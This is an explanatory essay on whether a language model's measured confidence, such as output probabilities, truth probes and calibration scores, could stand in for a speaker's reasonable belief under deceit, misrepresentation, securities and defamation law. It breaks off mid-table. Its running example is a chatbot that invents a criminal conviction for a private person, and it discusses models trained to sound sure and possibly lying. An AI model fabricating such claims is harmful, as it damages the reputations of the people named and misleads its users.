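# Whether a language model's internal confidence can stand in for a speaker's reasonable belief

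## What is a speaker's reasonable belief, and what might match it in a language model?

Reasonable belief is a standard that courts, and people in ordinary life, use to judge someone who has said something false. A speaker meets it if she believed what she said and had adequate grounds for believing it. Meeting the standard often spares her liability or reduces it. The standard is hard to apply to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, because they produce false statements in fluent, confident prose and philosophers dispute whether they believe anything at all. But engineers can take measurements inside a model, including the probability it gives to each word and internal patterns that sometimes separate true statements from false ones. These measurements might partly substitute for a human speaker's belief, or they might only appear to.

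Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot about a man who has applied to rent her flat, giving his full name and town. The chatbot answers that he has a 2019 conviction for fraud. The model has invented the conviction. The man has no criminal record, he is not a public figure, and no court or newspaper has ever linked him to a crime. The landlord lets the flat to someone else.

Regulators and courts have already received allegations of this sort. Smith (2025), in *A man filed a complaint against OpenAI saying ChatGPT falsely accused him*, reported a complaint that ChatGPT had falsely accused a man of killing his own children. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), in the Delaware Superior Court, the plaintiff alleges that Google's AI tools attributed to him a fictitious assault conviction and a fictitious guilty plea over a shooting.

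Suppose a letting agent had told the landlord the same thing. A court would want to know where he got it. He might have misread a list of court hearings and confused two men with similar names, heard it in a pub and half believed it, or made it up because a friend wanted the flat. The words and the harm to the applicant are the same each time, but most people would judge the three agents very differently, and so would a court in many kinds of case.

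### Belief and grounds

Reasonable belief has a subjective part and an objective part. The subjective part concerns the speaker's mind, here whether the agent believed that the applicant had a conviction. The objective part concerns the basis for the belief, here whether a sensible person with the agent's information would have believed it too.

Belief and adequate grounds can occur separately. The agent who misread the list believed what he said, but his grounds were inadequate because a second look would have revealed his mistake. More rarely, an agent might have adequate grounds for a statement he does not believe. For example, he might pass on a reputable screening firm's report as fact even though he thinks, on a hunch, that the firm has the wrong man.

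English judges separated belief from reasonable grounds for belief in a dispute about steam trams. In the 1880s, a private Act of Parliament let the Plymouth, Devonport and District Tramways Company run trams by animal power, and by steam if the Board of Trade consented. In February 1883 its directors issued a prospectus telling investors that the company had the right to use steam, without mentioning the need for consent. Sir Henry Peek bought shares, the Board allowed steam on only parts of the line, and the company failed. Peek sued the directors for deceit, the civil wrong of causing someone loss by fraud. The directors testified that they had taken the consent for granted. One of them, a barrister named Wilde, had reasoned that the Board had already seen the plans and raised no objection. The trial judge believed them, but the Court of Appeal held them liable because they had no reasonable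 ground for their belief.

The House of Lords reversed that decision in *Derry v Peek* (1889). Lord Herschell held that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false, does not believe it is true, or makes it recklessly, without caring whether it is true. He treated the third case as an instance of the second, since a person who does not care whether a statement is true can have no real belief in it. An honest belief defeats a charge of fraud, even if the speaker had poor grounds for it. A speaker who knowingly says something false is liable whatever his motive, even if he meant no harm.

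The definition of fraud separates whether a speaker held a belief from whether the belief was reasonable, but poor grounds can still be evidence that the speaker didn't hold it. Lord Herschell called the ground of an alleged belief "a most important test of its reality", and thought an alleged belief could have so little basis that a court would conclude the speaker never held it. He also said he would consider someone fraudulent if they "had shut his eyes to the facts".

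A judge cannot look into a director's head, so Lord Herschell worked by comparison. He asked whether a reasonable man in the directors' position, with their knowledge, would be likely to believe what they said they had believed. He noticed that a General Hutchinson, who obviously knew the terms of the Act, had made the same mistake in his own report to the Board of Trade. The comparison depends on "our own experience of the ways of men", which is a poor guide to a computer program. If a letting agent has no source for a conviction, a court can fairly infer that he made it up and knew it, but a model with no source might contain nothing that marks the claim as false. However, engineers can measure what happens inside a model, which nobody could do with the directors.

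### When the speaker must prove both halves

Lord Herschell reached his conclusion with some reluctance. He thought there was much to be said for making company promoters liable for careless statements, but that the legislature would have to do it. The UK Parliament later imposed such liability for statements that lead people into contracts, in the *Misrepresentation Act 1967*. Under section 2(1), a party whose false statement leads another into a loss-making contract must pay damages as if he had been fraudulent, unless he proves both parts of the test, that he "had reasonable ground to believe and did believe" the facts were true.

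The belief also has to last until the parties make the contract. A seller who honestly says on Monday that a roof is sound, and learns on Tuesday that it leaks, cannot rely on Monday's belief if the buyer signs on Wednesday. This makes it harder to substitute a measurement of a model's confidence for the belief, since a measurement taken while the model writes an answer covers only that moment.

A speaker who proves he reasonably believed a false statement can still face legal consequences for it. His belief does more to determine how much he owes than whether he was wrong. *Chapter 9 key facts checklists*, by Poole, Devenney and Shaw-Mellors, classifies misrepresentations as fraudulent, negligent or wholly innocent. Even when a misrepresentation is wholly innocent, a court may rescind the contract or award damages instead.

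American securities law has a rule similar to the 1967 one, but stricter. A company that offers securities to the public files a registration statement. If that document contains an important untruth, investors can sue the directors, the underwriters and the accountants who certified parts of it. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, a director can avoid liability by proving that he had, "after reasonable investigation, reasonable ground to believe and did believe" that the statement was true. The standard of reasonableness is the care of a prudent man managing his own property. A director must therefore have investigated, even if the evidence he already had supported the statement.

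The section sets a weaker test for passages that rest on another expert's authority, such as an auditor's figures. A director need only prove that he did not believe those passages were untrue and had no reasonable ground to believe so. In terms of credence, a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1, the ordinary test requires a high credence, while the weaker test requires only one that is not low. A director with a credence of 0.5 would fail the ordinary test but might pass the weaker one. The statute gives no numerical thresholds, so anyone who wants to substitute a model's number for a belief would have to set them.

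The company that issued the securities cannot use these defences. It is liable for the false statement whatever its directors believed, so Congress was willing to impose liability regardless of belief when it wanted someone to be responsible for a document's accuracy.

### Defamation

The invented conviction is first of all a matter of defamation, the law of false statements that damage a reputation. Older English defamation law gave little weight to the speaker's state of mind. In *Hulton & Co. v. Jones* (1909), a newspaper had published defamatory statements about "Artemus Jones", a name it meant to be fictitious. Acquaintances of a real Artemus Jones thought the article was about him, and the House of Lords let him sue. A chatbot does something close to this when it invents a damaging claim that readers take to be about a real person, and under that rule nobody would need to ask what the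 chatbot believed.

American law moved far from this in the 1960s. L. B. Sullivan, an elected commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, had won $500,000 from the New York Times and four Black clergymen over an advertisement that contained factual errors. In *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a public official must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term is misleading, because it has nothing to do with spite.

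The U.S. Supreme Court considered what counts as reckless four years later, in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968). St. Amant, a candidate for office in Louisiana, had read out on television a union member's answers to his questions, one of which falsely accused a deputy sheriff named Thompson of dealing in money with a union boss. Louisiana's highest court found St. Amant reckless because he had no personal knowledge of Thompson and had not checked with the union office. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. It required evidence that St. Amant had in fact entertained "serious doubts as to the truth of his publication", regardless of what a prudent person would have published or investigated. Thompson had no such evidence.

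This test depends almost entirely on the subjective half. According to a case digest in the Minnesota Legislative Reference Library, reckless disregard requires substantially more than the absence of a reasonable belief. One objection is that the test rewards people for not finding out whether what they say is true. Justice White, who wrote the opinion, conceded that it might be said to put "a premium on ignorance", but he accepted this because he thought a rule of ordinary care would frighten people out of criticising officials. Justice Fortas dissented, arguing that St. Amant had a duty to check an accusation of crime before broadcasting it.

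White did not, however, accept a defendant's word alone as proof of good faith, which for a statement means saying what one believes without ignoring known doubts. A claim of good faith is unlikely to persuade a court if the defendant fabricated the story, imagined it, or took it wholly from an unverified anonymous telephone call. Fabrication counts so heavily against a person because people generally know when they are making something up. A criminal conviction invented by a language model looks like a clear case of fabrication, but whether the model has anything comparable to that knowledge is an experimental question, so the court's inference cannot simply be applied to it.

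The applicant for the flat would not have to prove actual malice to win damages, because he is a private person. The leading case, *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), is similar to his. A magazine called Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, a "Communist-fronter" and falsely implied that he had a criminal record. Its managing editor checked nothing and knew nothing about Gertz beyond what he read in the article, so he had no doubts that Gertz could prove. The U.S. Supreme Court held that private people do not have to prove actual malice, and that states may choose their own standard so long as they do not impose liability without fault. *AI defamation suits test anti-SLAPP shields and speaker rights* (Vu, 2025), a review of the first AI cases, explains that states usually choose negligence. Actual malice depends on what the editor believed, while negligence is an objective test, so an editor who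 sincerely believes an article he never checked can be negligent without acting with actual malice.

The speaker's state of mind also affects which damages a private plaintiff can recover. A plaintiff who proves only negligence can recover for actual injury, which includes humiliation and lost standing as well as lost money. Under *Gertz*, a plaintiff who seeks punitive damages, or damages that a jury may presume without proof of harm, must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

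In the defamation law of England and Wales, a speaker's belief matters mainly to the defences. The UK Parliament's *Defamation Act 2013* makes substantial truth a defence whatever the speaker thought. Section 3 protects honest opinion and, unusually, splits the burden of proof. The defendant must show that an honest person could have held the opinion on the basis of some fact that existed at the time. The defendant need not have relied on that fact or even known it, so this objective test does not depend on the speaker's state of mind. The claimant can then defeat the defence by showing that the defendant did not hold the opinion.

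Section 4 protects statements on matters of public interest if the defendant reasonably believed that publishing them was in the public interest. An editor could believe this while unsure whether the allegation was true. None of these defences would protect the letting agent, because he made a false claim of fact rather than expressing an opinion, and one applicant's supposed record is hardly a matter of public interest.

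### What a measurement would have to show

The rules therefore call for different things, and a reading from inside a model that satisfied one of them could be useless for another.

| Rule | Required state of mind | Who must prove it | What a measurement inside a model would have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceit (England) | No honest belief in the statement | Claimant | That the model's internal state marked the claim as false, or took no side, when the model produced it |
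| Misrepresentation before a contract (England and Wales) | Belief on reasonable grounds, lasting until the contract | Speaker | That the internal state favoured the claim, and that such confidence is usually right for claims of that kind |
| Securities registration statements (US) | Belief on reasonable grounds, after reasonable investigation | Defendant; the issuing company has no such defence | The same, plus a record of the checks behind the claim, which a confidence figure does not contain |
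| Defamation of a public official or public figure (US) | Knowledge that the statement is false, or serious doubts about it | Claimant, by clear and convincing proof | A strong internal sign that the claim was probably false, present as the model made it |
| Defamation of a private person (US) | Usually negligence; sincere belief does not excuse a lack of care | Claimant | Little about belief; low confidence might show that a warning or a check was within easy reach |
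| Honest opinion (England and Wales) | An honest person could hold the opinion, and the speaker does | Defendant proves the first part; claimant disproves the second | Whether the model's internal assessment matched the opinion it gave |
| Publication in the public interest (England and Wales) | Reasonable belief that publishing serves the public interest | Defendant | An assessment of the value of publishing, which is separate from any assessment of truth |

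The third column matters as much as the last because many readings will be ambiguous. In a deceit case the claimant carries the burden of proof, so an ambiguous reading helps whoever is responsible for the chatbot. Under the 1967 Act that party has to prove reasonable belief, so the same reading would lose them the case.

The last column is also hypothetical for now. In *Starbuck*, the Delaware Superior Court looked for actual malice in the people at Google responsible for the output, as it would with a newspaper, and not in the model.

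### How a language model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. For a question *x* and an answer made of tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

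P(answer | *x*) = P(*t*₁ | *x*) × P(*t*₂ | *x*, *t*₁) × … × P(*t*ₙ | *x*, *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ₋₁)

These are the model's output probabilities. The model computes them by turning the text into long lists of numbers and transforming those lists through many layers of arithmetic. The intermediate numbers are called its activations.

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. In post-training, developers then reward some kinds of answers over others, which shapes how the model replies to users, including its tone, how readily it admits ignorance, and when it refuses. Many current models also write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer.

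Output probabilities are easy to misread as the chance that a claim is true. Suppose the chatbot has written that the applicant "has a 2019 conviction for", and gives "fraud" a probability of 0.4 and "theft" 0.25 (the figures are only for illustration). The sentence already assumes a conviction, so these probabilities only rank ways of finishing it. They leave out the possibility that he has a clean record, so 0.4 is not the probability that he committed fraud. A true statement may also have a dozen equally natural phrasings, each with a low probability. Researchers therefore tend to measure confidence indirectly. They might ask the model whether the conviction is real and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no", or ask the landlord's question twenty times and see whether the crime changes.

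### Three candidates

A model's internal confidence is an estimate of the chance that its statement is correct. Researchers can take this estimate from output probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, or activations. It differs from stated confidence, which is the certainty the model expresses in its answer. The chatbot told the landlord about the conviction without expressing doubt, but its internal confidence may have been high or low.

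If internal confidence is calibrated, it could supply something like the objective half. Calibration means that confidence agrees with accuracy, so that of all the claims a model holds at 0.8, about 80% are true:

P(claim is true | confidence = *c*) = *c*

If the model's claim about the conviction came with a calibrated confidence of 0.95, that would be some reason to rely on it. But it would be an odd sort of ground, because a letting agent asked for his grounds would produce a court record, not his hit rate. A hit rate also describes a whole class of claims, so a model could be well calibrated over thousands of questions about history and chemistry and still be badly wrong about the criminal records of obscure people, where an error does the most damage. A confidence score also doesn't show that anyone investigated the claim, as section 11 would require.

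A truth probe is the natural candidate for the subjective half. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations. They feed the model statements they know to be true or false, record the activations, and fit the classifier to tell the two groups apart. The simplest version finds a direction in the space of activations that separates true statements from false ones, called a truth direction, and scores a new statement by how far along that direction it falls. If the probe scored the claim about the applicant's conviction as false while the chatbot was asserting it, the result would look much like Lord Herschell's statement made without belief in its truth. Whether such a state counts as belief is a separate and contested question.

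Lie detectors also bear on the subjective half of reasonable belief, because they test for good faith. A lie is a statement the speaker believes is false, and some definitions also require an intent to deceive. Unlike a truth probe, which scores the claim, a lie detector looks for signals that differ when a model says something at odds with its internal state. That mismatch is close to what a claimant has to prove in deceit, or a public figure in a defamation suit. A negative result is harder to interpret, because the chatbot may have been honestly mistaken about the applicant, or may have had no view about him and simply completed a plausible sentence.

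The second possibility seems quite likely for an invented conviction, and the legal tests treat it differently. Under *Derry v Peek*, a speaker with no view of the truth has no honest belief, so a false statement from him is fraudulent. Under *St. Amant*, however, the claimant must show that the speaker had serious doubts, which a speaker with no view may never have had.

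## Does a language model have beliefs, and does a speaker need them?

In a case of deceit or actual malice, a court has to find out what the speaker believed. If a language model has no beliefs, measuring its activations cannot show what it believed. Philosophers disagree about whether models have beliefs and about whether a speaker has to believe a statement to make it properly. If people can properly make statements they don't believe, a model without beliefs might still meet a sensible standard.

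### The case against machine belief

Some critics think that a system cannot learn what words mean from text alone. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued this in 2020 with a story about an octopus. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) retells it. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through a cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages so well that it can imitate one of them, though it has never seen anything on land. Then one islander invents a catapult and describes it to the other. According to Bender and Koller, the octopus cannot understand what a catapult is or work out how one behaves, because it has encountered only words. By the same argument, the landlord's chatbot could not understand what "conviction" means.

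Other sceptics point to what developers built these systems to do. Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* distinguishes a liar, who must have a view of the truth in order to hide it, from a bullshitter, who does not care what is true. Some philosophers have concluded that ChatGPT is a bullshitter in this sense. They argue that it either has no intentions, and so no intention to tell the truth, or has intentions that come from its designers, who built it to produce convincing, human-sounding text. In both cases truth is incidental, as it is for a student who bluffs through an essay and gets a few things right. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) extends the argument to post-training. Human raters tend to mark down answers that admit ignorance, so a model trained on their ratings learns to sound sure.

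Lord Herschell counted a false statement as fraudulent if the speaker did not care whether it was true. If the argument is right that chatbots don't care about truth, every false statement they make would fit that description, and measuring the model's confidence in any of them would be pointless. But indifference seems culpable only in a speaker who could have cared, since nobody would call a parrot a fraud for repeating a slander.

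Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think such arguments confuse the goal of training with how a system meets it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and people track the truth about many things because it helps them do that. A model might track the truth for a similar reason since, as Goldstein and Levinstein point out, some internal grasp of physics makes it easier to predict the next word of a physics textbook.

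Their clearest evidence comes from a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from games of Othello. The model learned to produce legal moves without being given the rules or shown a board. Using probes on its activations, the researchers could identify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they edited the activations to change a square, the model's moves changed to suit the altered board, so it was using the information. It also produced legal moves equally well in games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, though the researchers had left all such games out of its training.

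Othello has fixed rules, though, and a model that tracks the board may not track who has a criminal record. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite later work in which models passed the usual tests but varied in how coherent their internal pictures of the world were. They have no firm view about the octopus, but they note that a clever enough reader of text can form hypotheses about what produced it, as scientists do about things too small to see, and that many models now process images as well as words.

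### From representing to believing

A system can represent the world without believing anything about it. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with imagination. Someone who isn't the head chef of a French restaurant can imagine that he is without making a mistake, but if he believes it, his belief is defective, because beliefs are supposed to be true. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text are supposed to improve its predictions, whether or not they are true, so on this view the model has no beliefs. Post-training that rewards truthful answers can change that, because the internal states are then also supposed to be true.

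Hofweber and colleagues admit that human raters can only reward what they take to be true, and DeVilling complains that raters often reward something else. If both are right, whether a chatbot has beliefs depends partly on what its developer told raters to look for. A litigant could investigate those instructions through company records, without examining the model's internals.

Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson require less. They hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is the best way to explain what it does. Dispositionalists hold that believing something means being disposed to act as if it were true. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents can have beliefs on a wide range of accounts, including a dispositional one. A language agent is a program that uses a language model to keep written records of its observations and plans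 and to act on them. Suppose the landlord had used one, and it had noted the applicant's conviction, drafted a refusal and moved on to the next candidate. We would struggle to describe that behaviour without saying that the agent believed the applicant had a conviction. A chatbot that writes one sentence about him gives an interpreter far less behaviour to explain.

These accounts face a problem, which is that models can respond very differently to small changes in wording. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. If the chatbot reports a conviction when the landlord asks one way and denies it when she asks another, no single belief explains both answers.

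### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look inside the model, which researchers can examine far more closely than a human brain. They propose four conditions that an internal state should meet before we treat it as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires that the answers researchers read from a model's internal state be mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer. A state that did no better than chance on the capitals of well-known countries would fail. A high score is not enough, because other properties coincide with truth on any practical set of test questions. A state that tracked "most Westerners believe this" or "this is true and easy to check online" would score almost as well as one that tracked "this is true". Herrmann and Levinstein earlier found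 that a probe with high accuracy on plain sentences lost most of it once they added sentences containing "not".

They considered asking for reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, but decided against it because reasonableness is much harder to test. It is hard to say which false things a model should believe after reading most of the good text on the internet. Choosing accuracy is sensible for engineers, but reasonable belief matters in law mainly when the statement is false, and accuracy tests give little information about which of a model's errors were reasonable.

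The coherence condition requires the readings of related claims to be consistent. If a state marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should treat "seven is larger than two" and "two is smaller than seven" alike. The readings should also be consistent for combinations, such as two claims joined by "and". Researchers can check this without knowing which claims are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other. Coherence alone is too weak, because a state that tracked what most Westerners believe might be just as coherent as one that tracked truth.

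Uniformity requires the same method of reading to work across subjects. A state would fail if it marked truth along one direction for sentences about cities and along an unrelated direction for sentences about plants. This matters in the landlord's case because researchers can train a probe only on settled facts, so they would have to apply a probe trained on geography and arithmetic to the criminal record of a man they know nothing about. Herrmann and Levinstein reported weak evidence against uniformity, since the truth direction seemed to shift even between positive and negative sentences about cities. They call uniformity a pragmatic condition. A model that fails it might still track truth piecemeal, but nobody could read its beliefs on a new subject with any assurance.

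Finally, the model has to use the state when it produces text. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. Researchers then shift its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it used the state. If its answer stays the same, the probe may have found information that the model contains but doesn't use. The test is harder to interpret for more complicated behaviour, because a model built to deceive would benefit from accurate beliefs as much as an honest one would, but would use them differently.

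The four conditions apply at a single moment. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs should be over time, but the Misrepresentation Act requires the belief to last until the contract is made. Unless a developer adds memory, a model begins every conversation in the same state. If the landlord corrects the chatbot on Monday, it won't have the correction when she opens a new conversation on Wednesday.

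### Why a word's probability is not a credence

Serious doubt comes in degrees, so a substitute for belief would probably have to supply credences, which are degrees of confidence in a proposition. A model's output probabilities are not credences, because each is the probability of a token following a particular string of text, and the same proposition can be worded in different ways. For example, a model can give "yes" one probability after "Does he have a conviction?" and another after "Is it true that he has a conviction?", although both questions are about the same proposition.

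Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that researchers who report such numbers as a model's confidence generally mean it literally. They point out that these researchers want honest models and distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a well-calibrated person. Keeling and Street also argue that models may plausibly have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. A model's activations carry information about which statements are true, but they would carry the same information if they encoded a desire that happened to correlate with truth.

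Their epistemic claim is the most damaging for anyone who wants to put such a number before a court. Even if models have credences, the methods used to measure them may not track them, so the reported figures could be generally false. A developer might sincerely report a model's confidence as 0.9 and be wrong, even if the model does have a credence about the matter.

Keeling and Street go through the methods in turn. If researchers ask a model how confident it is, the software picks the reply partly at random, so a single reply may not be typical. Asking many times and counting the answers reduces that problem, but the counts depend on settings outside the model. One of these is temperature, *T*, which controls how varied the text is. The model gives each possible token a raw score *x*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

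P(token *k*) = exp(*x*ₖ / *T*) / Σᵢ exp(*x*ᵢ / *T*)

Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.30, and no other token matters. At a temperature of 0.5, "yes" rises to about 0.84, and at 2 it falls to about 0.60, though nothing inside the model has changed. Keeling and Street suggest that 1 is the least arbitrary setting because developers typically train models at that value. But even at that setting, they say, nobody has explained why the frequency of an answer should reveal a credence.

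Hofweber and colleagues are more optimistic, and define a credence directly from output probabilities. They put the question "Is it the case that *p*?" to the model and add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, such as "yes", "yeah" and "indeed". Call this total *as*(*p*), for assent, and the matching total for disagreement *ds*(*p*), for dissent. The credence is the share of assent:

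cr(*p*) = *as*(*p*) / (*as*(*p*) + *ds*(*p*))

Keeling and Street consider a formula like this one and reject it because it ignores answers such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the claim. Hofweber and colleagues leave out hedged answers so that researchers can later check whether a model's hedges match its credence. The omission matters a lot for obscure people. If a model gave a probability of 0.02 to agreeing that the applicant has a conviction, 0.01 to disagreeing and 0.97 to replying that it cannot tell, the formula would produce a credence of 0.67, making a model with no view appear to lean towards guilt.

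The formula also allows a model's credences in a claim and its negation to add up to something other than 1. Here is an example with invented figures:

| Question to the model | Assent | Dissent | Other replies | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it the case that he has a conviction? | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.54 / 0.90 = 0.60 |
| Is it the case that he does not have a conviction? | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.44 / 0.80 = 0.55 |

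The two credences add up to 1.15. Dividing by assent plus dissent makes the answers to one question add up to 1, but it doesn't make the credences for a question and its opposite do so. In a lawsuit, one side could cite the model's credence that there was a conviction and the other its credence that there wasn't, and both would be above one half.

Hofweber and colleagues accept that this result may be a fault in the model, but they don't count it against their definition, since people can have incoherent credences too. Whether it is a fault in the model depends on the training. A model trained only to predict text learned from documents that contradict one another, and it has no reason to be more consistent than they are. If post-training has given a model the aim of truth, its credences ought to obey the laws of probability, because every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival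 that is closer to the truth whatever the facts are, as the philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998. The Brier score, for example, measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared distances between each credence and the truth, counted as 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The pair 0.60 and 0.55 scores about 0.46 if the applicant has a conviction and 0.56 if he does not. The pair 0.525 and 0.475, which adds up to 1, scores about 0.45 and 0.55, so it is more accurate in both cases.

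Hofweber and colleagues say that the definition captures only revealed belief, the belief that shows in a model's answers, and that it would not work for a model able to lie. This limit is decisive for tests of good faith, because a claimant trying to show that a speaker knew a statement was false needs evidence of belief that is independent of the statement. If such evidence exists in a model, it will have to come from the model's activations.

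### The model or the character it plays

The discussion so far has treated the model as the believer, but a chatbot's users mostly deal with a character the model plays. Post-training teaches the model to act as a helpful assistant, and a user can also ask it to play a crooked letting agent in a short story. Nobody would hold the agent's lies against the model, so the assistant's sincere remarks may not be attributable to the model either.

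Goldstein and Levinstein address a closely related problem when they try to explain unstable answers. One possibility is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so that an instance playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem another instance wrote the day before. Another is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind all the conversations. Different answers would then show a gap between what the model believes and what it says.

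Suppose the chatbot tells the landlord that the applicant has a conviction and tells someone else that he has none. If each conversation is a separate agent, the two agents disagree, as two clerks in one office might, and each may be honest. If one believer is behind both conversations, it may have lied to one of the two people. A probe would not settle which account is right, because it reads activations from one conversation, and both the model's stored knowledge and the part it is playing shape those activations.

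### Asserting without believing

To assert something is to put it forward as true. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) sorts theories of assertion into four kinds, which define it by its norms, its effects, its causes or the commitments it brings. The norms bear most directly on reasonable belief. The philosopher Timothy Williamson proposed the knowledge rule, under which one must "assert p only if one knows p". Almost all philosophers accept that knowing something involves believing it, so a speaker without beliefs would break this rule with every assertion, even a true one. The rule is also stricter than section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act. A seller who makes an honest, well-grounded mistake about a roof breaks Williamson's rule, because nobody can know a falsehood, but his reasonable belief would be a defence under the Act.

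Jennifer Lackey argued in *Norms of Assertion* (2007) that a good assertion does not require belief. Her best-known example is Stella, a schoolteacher and devout Christian who believes in creationism purely on faith. Stella recognises that the scientific evidence overwhelmingly favours evolution, and she thinks her pupils should hear what the evidence supports. She therefore tells them that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, though she does not believe it. Lackey calls this a selfless assertion and thinks Stella has done nothing wrong as a speaker. Lackey's norm is that people should assert something only if it is reasonable for them to believe it, and that they should assert it at least partly for that reason.

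A defender of Williamson could answer that Stella speaks for her school or for biology, and that the knowledge belongs to them. The example is still persuasive, because most parents would prefer Stella to a sincere colleague who taught creationism. English law supports Lackey's view only in part. If Stella's statement had been false and had led someone into a contract, her good grounds alone would not have protected her from liability, because the 1967 Act also requires that she "did believe" it.

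Lackey's norm looks promising for machines because it doesn't require the speaker to believe the claim, which is the hardest requirement to establish. But it still assumes that the speaker could believe the claim and would be reasonable to do so. Stella meets this condition because she understands the evidence, even though she declines to follow it. Applying the norm to a model without beliefs would require rewriting it, perhaps to say that the information available to the model must support the claim and that the model must produce the claim because of that support. The invented conviction would fail this test, and we could tell without knowing what the model believed. For other statements, the model's internal confidence might be some evidence of support, and experiments like the one with the umbrella might show whether that support affected the answer.

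*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) describes a similar view of how knowledge passes from one party to another. On this view, a listener may learn from a sentence because some information state reliably caused it, even if that state isn't strictly a belief. Output that works this way could be "quasi-assertion". The paper expresses doubt, however, that current models take part in conversation as cooperative speakers do. DeVilling also sets mental states aside and judges an answer by whether its confidence matches the system's evidence. By that standard, a chatbot that gives a delivery date without access to shipping records has done something wrong, whether or not it believes anything about the parcel.

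### Whether a chatbot asserts at all

Norms of assertion apply to chatbots only if chatbots make assertions, and several philosophers deny that they do. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that their output is literally meaningless and that people who treat it as speech are engaging in a kind of make-believe, though they can still learn from it much as they learn from a scientific instrument. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI Assertion*, require that an asserter's output have the function of describing things and that the people dealing with the asserter be able to sanction it. They think that post-training for correctness might satisfy the first requirement, but that current models fail the second.

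*Chatting with Bots* (2024) treats the matter as a dilemma and resolves it by placing chatbots in an intermediate category, "proto-assertors". This fits the way people use chatbots, but it leaves open how much of the responsibility that comes with full assertion would also come with proto-assertion.

Many writers assign that responsibility to a chatbot's owner, treating the chatbot as a proxy that speaks on the owner's behalf. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, thinks this fails. In his view, either chatbots do not speak, or people need a broader notion of responsibility that could apply to the machines. The proxy view is awkward in the case of the invented conviction, because if the chatbot speaks for its owner, the belief that counts is the owner's, and the owner is a company where probably nobody had ever heard of the applicant.

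## How closely does a model's confidence match how often it is right?

A standard that doesn't require belief still needs some sign that a claim is well supported. A model's confidence could be that sign, but only if the claims it makes with high confidence are usually true. Meteorologists had the same worry about their forecasts long before chatbots existed, and computer scientists have borrowed their methods.

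### Measuring the match

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes easier and harder tests for a forecaster who gives a chance of rain each day. The easiest requires only that her average forecast equal the share of days on which it rained. The hardest, which the statistician Philip Dawid set out in 1982, requires that it rained on about 30% of the days she gave a 30% chance, about 80% of the days she gave 80%, and so on for every figure she uses. A perfectly calibrated language model would pass the hardest test with its answers, so about 80% of the answers it gave with 80% confidence would be right.

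Real models fall short of this, so researchers measure by how much. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort *N* answers into bins of similar confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. If bin *k* holds *n*ₖ answers,

ECE = Σₖ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

The Brier score does without bins. Here it is an average over the answers, where *c*ⱼ is the confidence in answer *j* and *z*ⱼ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

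Brier = (1 / *N*) × Σⱼ (*c*ⱼ − *z*ⱼ)²

Lower is better for both expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score. Suppose a model answers ten questions, five with confidence 0.9, of which four are right, and five with confidence 0.6, of which two are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2, and each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. For the Brier score, each right answer at 0.9 adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.6, each right answer adds 0.16 and each wrong one adds 0.36. The total is 2.25, so the average over ten answers is 0.225.

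Suppose another model gives 0.6 to all ten of its answers and also gets six right. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone work out which four answers are wrong. The model is calibrated but lacks discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Researchers measure discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

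| Model | Right answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
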